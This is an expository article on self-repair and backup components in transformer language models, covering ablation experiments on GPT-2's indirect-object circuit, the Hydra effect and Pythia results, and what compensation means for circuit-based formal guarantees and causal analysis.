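# Self-Repair and Backup Components in Neural Networks: What They Mean for Guarantees Based on Circuits

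## Circuits, ablation and guarantees

Self-repair is a change in some parts of a neural network that offsets the loss of another part. Researchers observe it when they disable part of a trained network to find out what that part does. The output changes less than expected because other parts now contribute more. A part whose contribution grows in this way is a backup component, and the part it stands in for is a primary component. Self-repair is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. It also matters for formal verification, because a proof based on one identified part of a network requires an assumption about all the other parts, and self-repair can make that assumption false.

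### From text to logits

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. A layer can remove earlier content from the stream only by adding the negative of that content.

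Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. The output of one head at position *i* is

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position *j*, W_V and W_O are fixed matrices, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. Those shares depend on how well a "query" vector computed at *i* matches a "key" vector computed at *j*, so whatever alters the query alters which positions the head copies from. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) moves nothing between positions: it passes the vector at each one through a layer of neurons and adds the result back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 117 million parameters, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, and so 144 heads.

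A component is any unit that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Since every component adds to the same stream, the final vector at a position is the sum r = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with the embedding as one of the terms. A normalisation step, LayerNorm, then rescales r, and the unembedding matrix multiplies the result to give one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a difference of 3.56 makes one token e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as the other. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the competing answer.

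Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used the sum to divide a logit among components. Holding the LayerNorm scaling factor at its value on a given input makes the path from r to the logits linear, so each component has its own term in the total. That term is the component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logits without passing through later components. A head with a direct effect near zero can still be indispensable, because later heads use what it added to the residual stream.

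### Ablation and patching

The standard test case is a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the competing answer is the subject, "John". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, still counted the task among the most studied in the field. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-2 small in *The price of knowing how a network computes* and found that equally accurate networks can differ in their circuits.

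To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value meant to carry no information about the task, and then to let everything downstream recompute. The intact model is the model with nothing ablated. Researchers use several replacement values:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components depend on the average output as a constant.
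- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs at this point and removes the information about which name.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component has on some other prompt, for example the same sentence with different people in it.

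*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats all of these as different strengths of one intervention. Patching is the general operation of setting a component's output to any chosen value, usually the one it takes on another input. Mueller and colleagues also count setting an output to zero as patching, which makes most ablations special cases of patching. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) instead treats patching from another input as one type of ablation.

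### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to produce a given behaviour, and its complement is every component outside it. Some researchers also specify which connections between components belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. Roughly, it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

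The computation starts at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream indicating that the name has occurred before and at which position. Four induction heads, which depend on two previous-token heads, produce much the same signal less directly.

Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then act at the last position, where the model predicts the word after "to". They attend to the second "John" and carry the signal from there into the queries of the name-mover heads, which lowers those heads' attention to "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the outputs the four heads would have if the other name were the repeated one. The average margin fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name by nearly as much as it had favoured the right one.

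Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, supply the answer. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. To check the copying, the researchers passed name tokens directly through each head's matrices. The input name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

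Two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, which reduces the margin in the intact model. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong. Negative heads may not play the same role in every model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, where the one active negative head attends only to the second mention of the subject and helps the right answer by lowering the logit of that name.

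The last eight heads are the backup name-movers. They do not normally move the indirect object to the output in the intact model, but a knockout experiment showed that they do so when the regular name-movers are disabled. Four of them closely resemble the regular name-movers in what they attend to and copy. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and another attends more to the first "John" and copies that.

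### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with the complement ablated, reproduces the model's behaviour. Suppose the intact model has a margin of 4.0, and the margin is 3.4 once a researcher has ablated the complement. The simplest score is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. But the margin may not be zero even with every component ablated. Suppose it is 1.0. Mueller and colleagues measure from that floor:

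(3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80

So the same circuit is 85% or 80% faithful, depending on the zero point.

For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues reported a gap of 0.46 between the circuit's average margin and the model's 3.56, which makes the circuit 87% faithful on the simpler score. They intervened only on attention heads and left every MLP layer in place, so the complement in this measurement is the other heads, not the rest of the network. The model cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The 87% is also an average, and Miller and colleagues found that the score varies widely from prompt to prompt. They also found that its median rises well above 100% under other reasonable ablation choices.

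A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit components the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, that run in parallel, where either one is enough for the right output. Each is perfectly faithful on its own, so measuring faithfulness cannot detect that a circuit containing only C₁ leaves out half the mechanism.

Completeness is the criterion that catches this. It asks how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's response when a researcher removes the same components from both. Write F(X) for the average margin when only the components in X run normally, M for the full model and C for the circuit. C is complete if, for every subset K of C, the difference

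|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In the example, take C₁ as the circuit and let K be all of C₁. The circuit without K is empty and fails. The model without K still has C₂ and succeeds, so the difference is large.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so nobody tests every one. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets at random and removed whole classes of heads, and found small differences both ways. They then used a greedy search, building K one piece at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit is therefore fairly faithful on average but clearly incomplete.

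### Formal guarantees and proof by parts

All the scores so far are measurements on samples, whereas a formal guarantee is a proof that some property holds for every input in a stated set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the usual form of the problem. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, a verifier must decide whether any input meets the condition and leads to an unsafe output. The guarantee holds exactly when no such input exists. "GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit on every prompt from the 15 templates" is a claim of this form. It is false despite the average margin of 3.56, because the model gets 0.7% of sampled prompts wrong.

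An older example from aviation shows what a true guarantee looks like. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) examined small networks that give drones turning advice to prevent collisions. Each network takes five numbers as input, including the distance and angle of the other aircraft. For one network, they proved that every input within 0.28 of the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) receives the advice "clear of conflict". The inputs are normalised, and distance is the sum of the differences in all five numbers. That region contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling could not have proved this. Sampling cannot guarantee a circuit's behaviour either. In experiments on vision models, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to an input can break the agreement between a model and a circuit chosen on sampled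 inputs.

Proofs of this sort become very expensive as networks grow. One response is to prove a system part by part. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, is the standard way to do so in model checking, the automated verification of hardware and software. Let the system consist of two parts, M₁ and M₂, let P be the property wanted of the whole, and let A be an assumption about M₂. The simplest rule has two premises:

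1. M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

M₁ and M₂ together therefore satisfy P, and the proof doesn't require analysing the combined system. Finding a suitable A is the hard part, because it must be strong enough for the first proof to work and weak enough to be true of M₂. If each part relies on an assumption about the other, the reasoning is circular and needs an inductive argument (over time, for instance) to be sound.

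Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a car that must stop at red lights. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and its contract is that the car stops within three seconds of receiving the input "red". M₂ is the neural network that classifies camera images, and its contract is that it outputs "red" for images of red lights. Together, the contracts imply that the car stops at red lights. But the second contract covers only the regions of images that a verifier has checked, so the car also needs a monitor that triggers a fail-safe when an image falls outside them. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly separates the perception network and its sensor from the controller and the vehicle's dynamics. Both examples keep the network whole and divide the system at an interface that engineers designed.

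A guarantee based on a circuit moves the boundary inside the network, between the circuit and its complement, the rest of the model. A circuit looks like a natural M₁ because it is small and reproduces most of the behaviour with the complement ablated. Compensation makes this use risky because the complement's contribution depends on what the circuit does, so an assumption about the complement that holds in the intact model can fail when the circuit is disabled.

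## Deciding what a guarantee claims about the place of a computation

Whether compensation undermines a guarantee depends on what the guarantee means. "This circuit produces the behaviour" can mean that the circuit can produce the behaviour, that nothing else in the model can, or only that the circuit is active whenever the behaviour occurs. A backup component can make one of these claims false and leave the others true.

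### Four claims about a circuit

Wang and colleagues write M(x) for the whole model's output on an input x, and C(x) for the output of the circuit alone. Let R(x) be the model's output with only the circuit knocked out. A guarantee can then include any of four claims.

| Claim | What must hold for every stated input x | Example from GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | M(x) shows the behaviour | The right name has the higher logit |
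| Sufficiency | C(x) matches M(x) within a stated tolerance | The 26 heads, with all other heads ablated, give nearly the same margin |
| Removal | R(x) does not show the behaviour | With the 26 heads ablated, the model no longer favours the right name |
| Monitoring | The circuit's activations reveal whether M(x) shows the behaviour | The name-movers' attention reveals which name the model will favour |

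Only the removal claim requires the model to compute the behaviour in one place. It is false if the model can produce the behaviour without the circuit, even through components that take over only once the circuit is off. A behaviour claim does not mention the circuit, though its proof may. A sufficiency claim can be true even if other parts could also produce the behaviour. A monitoring claim requires the circuit's state to track the behaviour, which it can do even if other components do the same work in parallel. Even a true removal claim doesn't show that the circuit computes the behaviour. Blanking out the input also stops the behaviour, even though the input doesn't compute it.

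A circuit can do well on a test of sufficiency and still fail a test of removal. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran separate tests of the two properties on six published circuits, treating a circuit as a set of connections between components. The indirect-object circuit did well on a relative test of sufficiency, since it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The removal test assumed that if a circuit alone is responsible for a task, the scores of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores. The indirect-object circuit failed this test, so the rest of GPT-2 small retained information relevant to the task. Of the four circuits found in trained transformers, only one passed, and it came from a toy transformer. That pass is weak evidence, because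 Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real dependence.

The circuit still matters a great deal, since knocking it out did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which concentrates a behaviour in a small circuit by further training, uses a similar control. It removes the whole circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and compares the result with removing the same number of random connections. This comparison can show that a circuit is unusually important, but a removal claim also requires the behaviour to disappear.

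A removal claim must also define "disabled", because the claim may hold for one replacement value and fail for another. When Shi and colleagues patched in outputs from similar prompts with the key words changed, knocking out the entire model had less effect than knocking out the indirect-object circuit. This did not happen under zero ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely" about the same neurons.

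### A model with a spare part

A toy model with two components shows how the four claims separate. It is an illustration and far simpler than any trained network. A signal s is 1 if the input calls for the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The primary component copies the signal, the backup supplies whatever the primary has failed to supply, and the output is their sum:

p = s

b = max(0, s − p)

y = p + b

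With s = 0, the output is 0 whichever components a researcher sets to zero. With s = 1, the results are:

| Intervention | p | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set p to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set b to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour claim "y = s" is true of the intact model on both inputs. If the circuit is {p}, the sufficiency claim is also true, because the output with b at zero is still p, which equals s.

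The removal claim is false because setting p to zero activates b, which keeps the output at 1. So {p} is also incomplete, like a circuit that contains only one of two identical sub-circuits. The smallest set of components for which a removal claim holds is {p, b}.

The monitoring claim holds only while p is undisturbed. In the intact model, p equals y on both inputs, so a monitor that reads p is always right. If something suppresses p, the monitor reads 0 when the output is 1, so it misses the behaviour. A weight edit that weakened p but not b could cause this. Suppressing b instead would not affect the monitor's accuracy.

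The sufficiency claim is also true of {b}. When p is set to zero, b equals s and the output is correct, even though b contributes nothing in the intact model. So we can't tell from a perfect faithfulness score which component normally produces the output.

A component can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't need it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines units whose activity has a readable meaning, such as one that distinguishes function words from content words. Ablating that unit's output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because training had spread the feature over many units. It concludes that the unit's firing is still faithful evidence that the model is using the feature. A monitoring claim about this unit could therefore succeed even though a removal claim would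 fail. But evidence that a feature is active doesn't establish that a particular output will follow.

### A contract that depends on its own component

The assume-guarantee rule suggests a tempting way to argue from the toy's intact behaviour to its behaviour without p. In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the rule's first premise is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. Here A is an assumption about M's environment, which *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) defines as everything outside the component. For p, the environment is b, and an obvious contract is

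⟨b = 0⟩ p ⟨y = s⟩

Under the contract, the output equals the signal if the rest of the model contributes nothing. The contract is correct, and its assumption is true of the intact model. Since p = s, the backup is max(0, s − s) = 0, so y = s. This proof isn't circular, because p = s follows from the definition of p without any assumption about b.

The proof that b = 0 assumes p = s, so it does not apply when p fails and outputs 0 instead of s. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the proof that the rest of the model would still contribute nothing and the output would be 0 + 0 = 0. Testing the intact model will not expose this mistake, because b is zero in every such test.

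To support reasoning about failure, an assumption must describe b for every value p might take. Here, b = max(0, s − p). Setting p = 0 gives b = s and y = s, so the same style of argument now refutes the removal claim. Safety engineers have long needed contracts of this type. In *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues start from the specification of a system in normal operation and automatically extend it to cover faults. The equivalent for a circuit is a contract that describes how the complement behaves when the circuit is off.

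Compensation also makes it harder to detect that a component has failed. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a procedure for locating faults with contracts, but it works only if the system as a whole has broken one of its guarantees. When p fails in the toy, the output is still correct, so nothing triggers a search. If an engineer searched anyway, the procedure would treat a component whose assumptions are violated as probably not at fault and trace the violation to its source. Here p's assumption that b = 0 is violated, so the trace leads away from p, the faulty component, to b. Since b stays at zero only while p works, the trace then leads back to p.

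Monitoring the assumption itself would help. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that developers cannot confirm assumptions about a program's environment before that environment is fixed, so they add a monitor that checks the assumptions while the program runs. In the toy example, a monitor on b would raise an alarm as soon as p failed. A trained network is easier to analyze than their setting in one respect, because its complement is fixed along with the weights and analysts can study the complement's response in advance. However, it is hard to know which of the many components to monitor.

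### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablating one component and looking for a change is what lawyers call a but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers showed decades ago that this test fails to detect some causes, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their analysis to neural networks.

An effect is overdetermined when several causes act together and each would have been enough alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by the but-for test neither rock broke it. Mueller's version for networks has two neurons that both excite a third, whose activation levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activation is the logistic function of its input, the input is −4 at rest, and each of the two neurons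 adds 8. The activation is then about 0.02 with neither neuron, 0.98 with one and 1.00 with both, so ablating either neuron alone lowers it by only about 0.02.

In preemption, one cause acts and a spare would have acted in its absence. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through where the bottle had been. The but-for test again fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) describes the standard diagram of this case, in which one neuron triggers the outcome and also inhibits the route from a spare. The toy model has this structure, with p inhibiting b.

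Mueller counts the backup heads of GPT-2 small as preemption, along with the "hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead calls the hydra effect overdetermination, a term it uses for any case with several independently sufficient pathways. Its example, which resembles a model with two identical sub-circuits, has output Y = A or B, where A and B both copy the input. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so preferring simpler circuits doesn't help choose between them. Mueller's distinction is more useful for a guarantee because the two kinds of case differ in what a researcher can observe in the intact model. Both pathways are active in the "or" model, but in the toy model b is zero on every ordinary input, so observation gives no hint that b matters.

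According to Mueller, simple ablation finds the active cause but misses the backup. That is right if compensation is partial. If b made up only half of the shortfall, setting p to zero would reveal p by lowering the output from 1 to 0.5. In the toy example, compensation is complete, so single ablations miss both components. David Lewis, whose 1973 account of causation Mueller draws on, treated but-for dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation. A large effect from an ablation is therefore evidence that the component matters, but a null result leaves the question open.

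How common overdetermination is in language models remains unclear. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that components with similar effects usually contribute additively, so each one's contribution can be measured. Some newer results suggest redundancy. In the largest circuit that *Circuit Condensation* found for a task of completing Python documentation, removing a single connection never lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more, although many small additive contributions could produce the same pattern. Additive contributions are a harder explanation to support for the results in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, where ablating a block of units had a super-additive effect, larger than the sum of the separate effects.

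Mueller suggests switching components on as well as off. When s = 0, setting either p or b to 1 makes the toy output 1, so this test finds both components. It shows what each one can do, but it can't establish which of them produced the output on an ordinary run.

### Holding the backup still

Formal theories of causation offer a way to answer that question. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes a situation by variables and equations that determine their values. Roughly, a set of variables having its actual values is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

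1. The variables do have those values, and the outcome does occur.
2. Some other variables can be frozen at their actual values such that changing the candidate cause prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the candidate cause satisfies the first two conditions.

In the Suzy and Billy case, the variable to freeze is "Billy's rock hits the bottle", which is false in the actual events. If it is held false and Suzy's throw is cancelled, the bottle stays intact, so her throw was a cause. No choice of variable to freeze makes Billy's throw a cause. The toy example works the same way, with b in place of "Billy's rock hits the bottle". Let the outcome be that y is at least 1. Freezing b at its actual value of 0 and setting p to 0 gives y = 0, so p is a cause of the outcome. The value of b is not a cause, because y is at least 1 whether b is 0 or 1. Freezing b at 0 is the same here as ablating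 it, so this result is already in the last row of the ablation table. The calculation also isolates the direct effect of p, since it stops b from responding.

The verdict is different for overdetermination, as in Halpern's example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. If we freeze the match at "dropped", the forest burns with or without lightning, so lightning alone isn't a cause. The lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it.

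These verdicts identify what produced an outcome, which can differ from what someone has to disable to prevent it. In the forest fire example, the pair is the cause, and preventing the fire requires removing both. In the toy example, p alone is the cause, but preventing the outcome requires removing both p and b. A researcher could therefore correctly identify the cause of a behaviour, by a good definition, and still make a false removal claim about it.

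Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to the freezing step. In the standard model Billy never misses an intact bottle, so the equations rule out a world where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still fails to hit. The toy has the same problem, because no input produces s = 1, p = 0 and b = 0 together. Dyrkolbotn would rather treat the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit as direct evidence that something blocked his throw. A researcher can force a network into the impossible state, which nobody can do with past events, but a real network's later components may respond strangely to a combination of values that never otherwise occurs.

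Dyrkolbotn also defines the two patterns so that they fit any theory of causation. An overdetermining cause is a cause under the theory but fails the but-for test. A preempted cause is not a cause under the theory, but would pass the but-for test, with its own value unchanged, if some of the theory's causes were different. On Halpern's theory, p is then an overdetermining cause, even though Mueller would call the case preemption. The backup b isn't a preempted cause, since its value changes from 0 to 1 when p fails. But if the signal is split into two copies, s₁ feeding p and s₂ feeding b, then s₂ is the preempted cause, because it stays at 1 throughout and becomes decisive once p is zero. The backup therefore already receives the input it needs in the intact model, although its output doesn't show this.

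Applying such definitions to a full-size network takes a lot of computation. Checking Halpern's second condition means searching for a suitable set of variables to freeze, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each variable. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, there are about 2 × 10⁴³. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the exhaustive search with random sampling and give each candidate cause a graded score. They acknowledge that sampling can miss a dependence that appears with only a few sets, which is a problem when looking for a rare backup.

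### Proofs about the intact model

Self-repair alone cannot refute a proof that the intact model behaves in a certain way. The proof for the toy has two cases, which cover every input. If s = 0, then p = 0, b = 0 and y = 0. If s = 1, then p = 1, b = 0 and y = 1. The proof ablates nothing, so it holds whatever happens when somebody sets p to zero. Self-repair can even support a stronger claim about behaviour. Because the toy has a backup, its output stays correct when either component fails.

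Deleting a circuit to remove an unwanted behaviour produces a new intact model with its own outputs. A claim that the deletion removed the behaviour is therefore a claim about how the edited network behaves. Its proof has to analyse the edited network, where the backup is already active, and cannot use any fact about the rest of the network that depended on the deleted circuit.

A behaviour claim can still fail without self-repair, because the proof is about C(x) and the claim is about M(x). If the toy gains a third component that always outputs −s, the circuit {p} run alone still outputs 1 when s = 1, but the intact model now outputs 0. A proof about the circuit must therefore bound the gap between the circuit and the model before its result applies to the model. If the circuit's margin is at least m on every stated input, and the model's margin never differs from it by more than ε, where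 ε is smaller than m, then the model's margin is at least m − ε and the model gives the right answer. The gap of 0.46 that Wang and colleagues measured for the indirect-object circuit cannot serve as ε, because it is a difference between averages and the proof needs a bound on what the complement contributes for every input.

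## Testing whether the rest of the model compensates

The backup is visible in the toy model's equations, but a trained network's equations are too long for that, so researchers test for compensation by experiment. They work out how much an ablation would reduce the output if no other component responded, then compare that with the actual reduction.

### Measuring self-repair

The test has five steps:

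1. Choose inputs on which the component matters, for example those where its direct effect on the right answer is large.
2. Run the intact model on each input, and record the component's direct effect and the margin.
3. Ablate the component, let everything downstream recompute, and record both numbers again.
4. Calculate how much each number changed. The change in direct effect is how much the margin would have changed if no other component had responded.
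5. Subtract this expected change from the observed change in margin. The result is the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda write the last step as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where DE is the component's direct effect. In both terms, Δ means the ablated value minus the intact value, so a loss is a negative number. They apply the equation to the logit of the correct next token. On a task with two competing answers, the margin can replace that logit as long as the direct effect is also measured on the margin.

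Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a margin of 4.0. After ablation it contributes 0.1, and the margin is 3.4. The expected change is 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.9, and the observed change is 3.4 − 4.0 = −0.6. Self-repair is therefore −0.6 − (−1.9) = 1.3, which means that the rest of the model made up 1.3 of the 1.9 lost, or 68%. Other margins after the same ablation would give other results:

| Margin after ablation | Observed change | Self-repair | Interpretation |
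|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.6 | Later components got worse too |
| 2.1 | −1.9 | 0 | No compensation |
| 3.4 | −0.6 | 1.3 | Partial compensation |
| 4.0 | 0 | 1.9 | Full compensation |
| 4.3 | +0.3 | 2.2 | Overshoot |

Rushing and Nanda call the case in the top row "downstream breakage". But a negative score can also indicate compensation if the ablated component was lowering the margin. For example, if a negative name-mover contributes −1.0, ablating that contribution to zero should raise the margin by 1.0. If the margin rises by only 0.4, self-repair is −0.6, because other components have offset most of the gain.

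The measure covers only direct effects, which Rushing and Nanda describe as a strong limitation. An S-inhibition head, for instance, works mainly by changing what the name-movers attend to, so its expected change is close to zero. The equation therefore counts any drop in the margin as breakage, even if other heads have replaced part of that head's signal. Rushing and Nanda also note anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired.

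### The founding experiments

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name-movers while checking whether they had overlooked any copies of the regular ones. They mean-ablated all three name-movers in GPT-2 small at once, and the average margin fell by only 5%, a drop of less than 0.2 from the original 3.56. They then looked for heads that now affected the output directly and labelled the eight with the largest influence as backups, so the number eight is a cut-off they chose.

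They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work when parts are missing. They did not test this guess, and they left open whether the effect existed beyond the one task they studied.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a larger model on a different task. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, using 15 substitutions for each ablation because single substitutions gave noisy results. They measured the logit of the token to which the intact model assigned the highest probability.

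*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* measures how much ablating a layer lowers the logit of the model's top token. The researchers expected the drop to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect on that logit, since ablation removes that effect and may also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the drop was smaller. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially while other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Later MLP layers also contributed to the recovery by lowering the top token's logit less than usual.

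To measure the total response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. The slope of the fitted line, rather than the variance explained, measures the size of the compensation. The slope was below one at every layer after the 13th, so compensation was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

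Chinchilla 7B compensates even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the earlier guess that dropout explains compensation. It rules out dropout as a general explanation, but dropout could still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and the one on Chinchilla removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate for the loss of single heads on general text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on 1 million tokens from the Pile, its training dataset, and compared the head's average direct effect with the average change in the correct token's logit. Ablating many of the heads lowered the logit by less than their direct effect. The same was true of many later-layer heads in other models, including GPT-2, Llama-7B and other sizes of Pythia.

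For the comparison between models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. A head contributes little on most tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect noise. The filtered results therefore don't measure the typical amount of repair across all text. The filter may also increase the measured repair, because other components probably favour the right token in the same places, which strengthens the part of self-repair due to normalisation.

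Together, the three experiments show that compensation is common across models, tasks and sizes of component. Layers can also offset each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output on ordinary text in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is not one of the five, even though it has the best-known backup heads, so this kind of correction can't account for every case of self-repair.

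### How much the amount varies

Averages hide how much self-repair varies between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. For two of the heads, the model repaired the ablation on average, but on some tokens it recovered far less than the head's direct effect, and on others it recovered more, so that the ablation improved the prediction. A third head often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate for this head almost completely.

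Variation between prompts makes repair percentages unreliable. Suppose ablating a head should lower the model's score by 2.0 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, and the rest of the model restores 1.0 and 0.2. The repair is 50% on the first prompt and 1,000% on the second, an average of 525%. Dividing the total repair by the total expected drop gives 1.2 / 2.02, or 59%. Capping each percentage at 100 also avoids extreme values, but it hides every case where the repair exceeds the expected drop. A guarantee should therefore include the raw changes for individual prompts alongside any summary.

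The amount of repair also varies with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the indirect-object task on six Pythia models. They zeroed the output of the heads that retrieve the right name, and adjusted the damage so that each model should lose about 0.8 from its margin. The table gives their average results on 2,000 new prompts. The last column is the average repair divided by the average expected loss.

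| Model | Expected loss | Observed loss | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative loss means that the margin rose. The three smaller models overcompensated, and the three larger ones recovered less than half. These results come from a single task, so they don't establish that large models compensate less in general. They do show that a removal test on a small model is weak evidence about a larger one, even within the same family.

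The rest of the model can also compensate when heads are damaged but not fully ablated. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Someone who compresses or edits a model could therefore damage a circuit considerably and see little change in the output.

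Part of the variation may come from the ablation methods themselves. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. If a neuron has activation *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner, the "dose" of replacing *a* with a value *v* is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its value between the two statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement.

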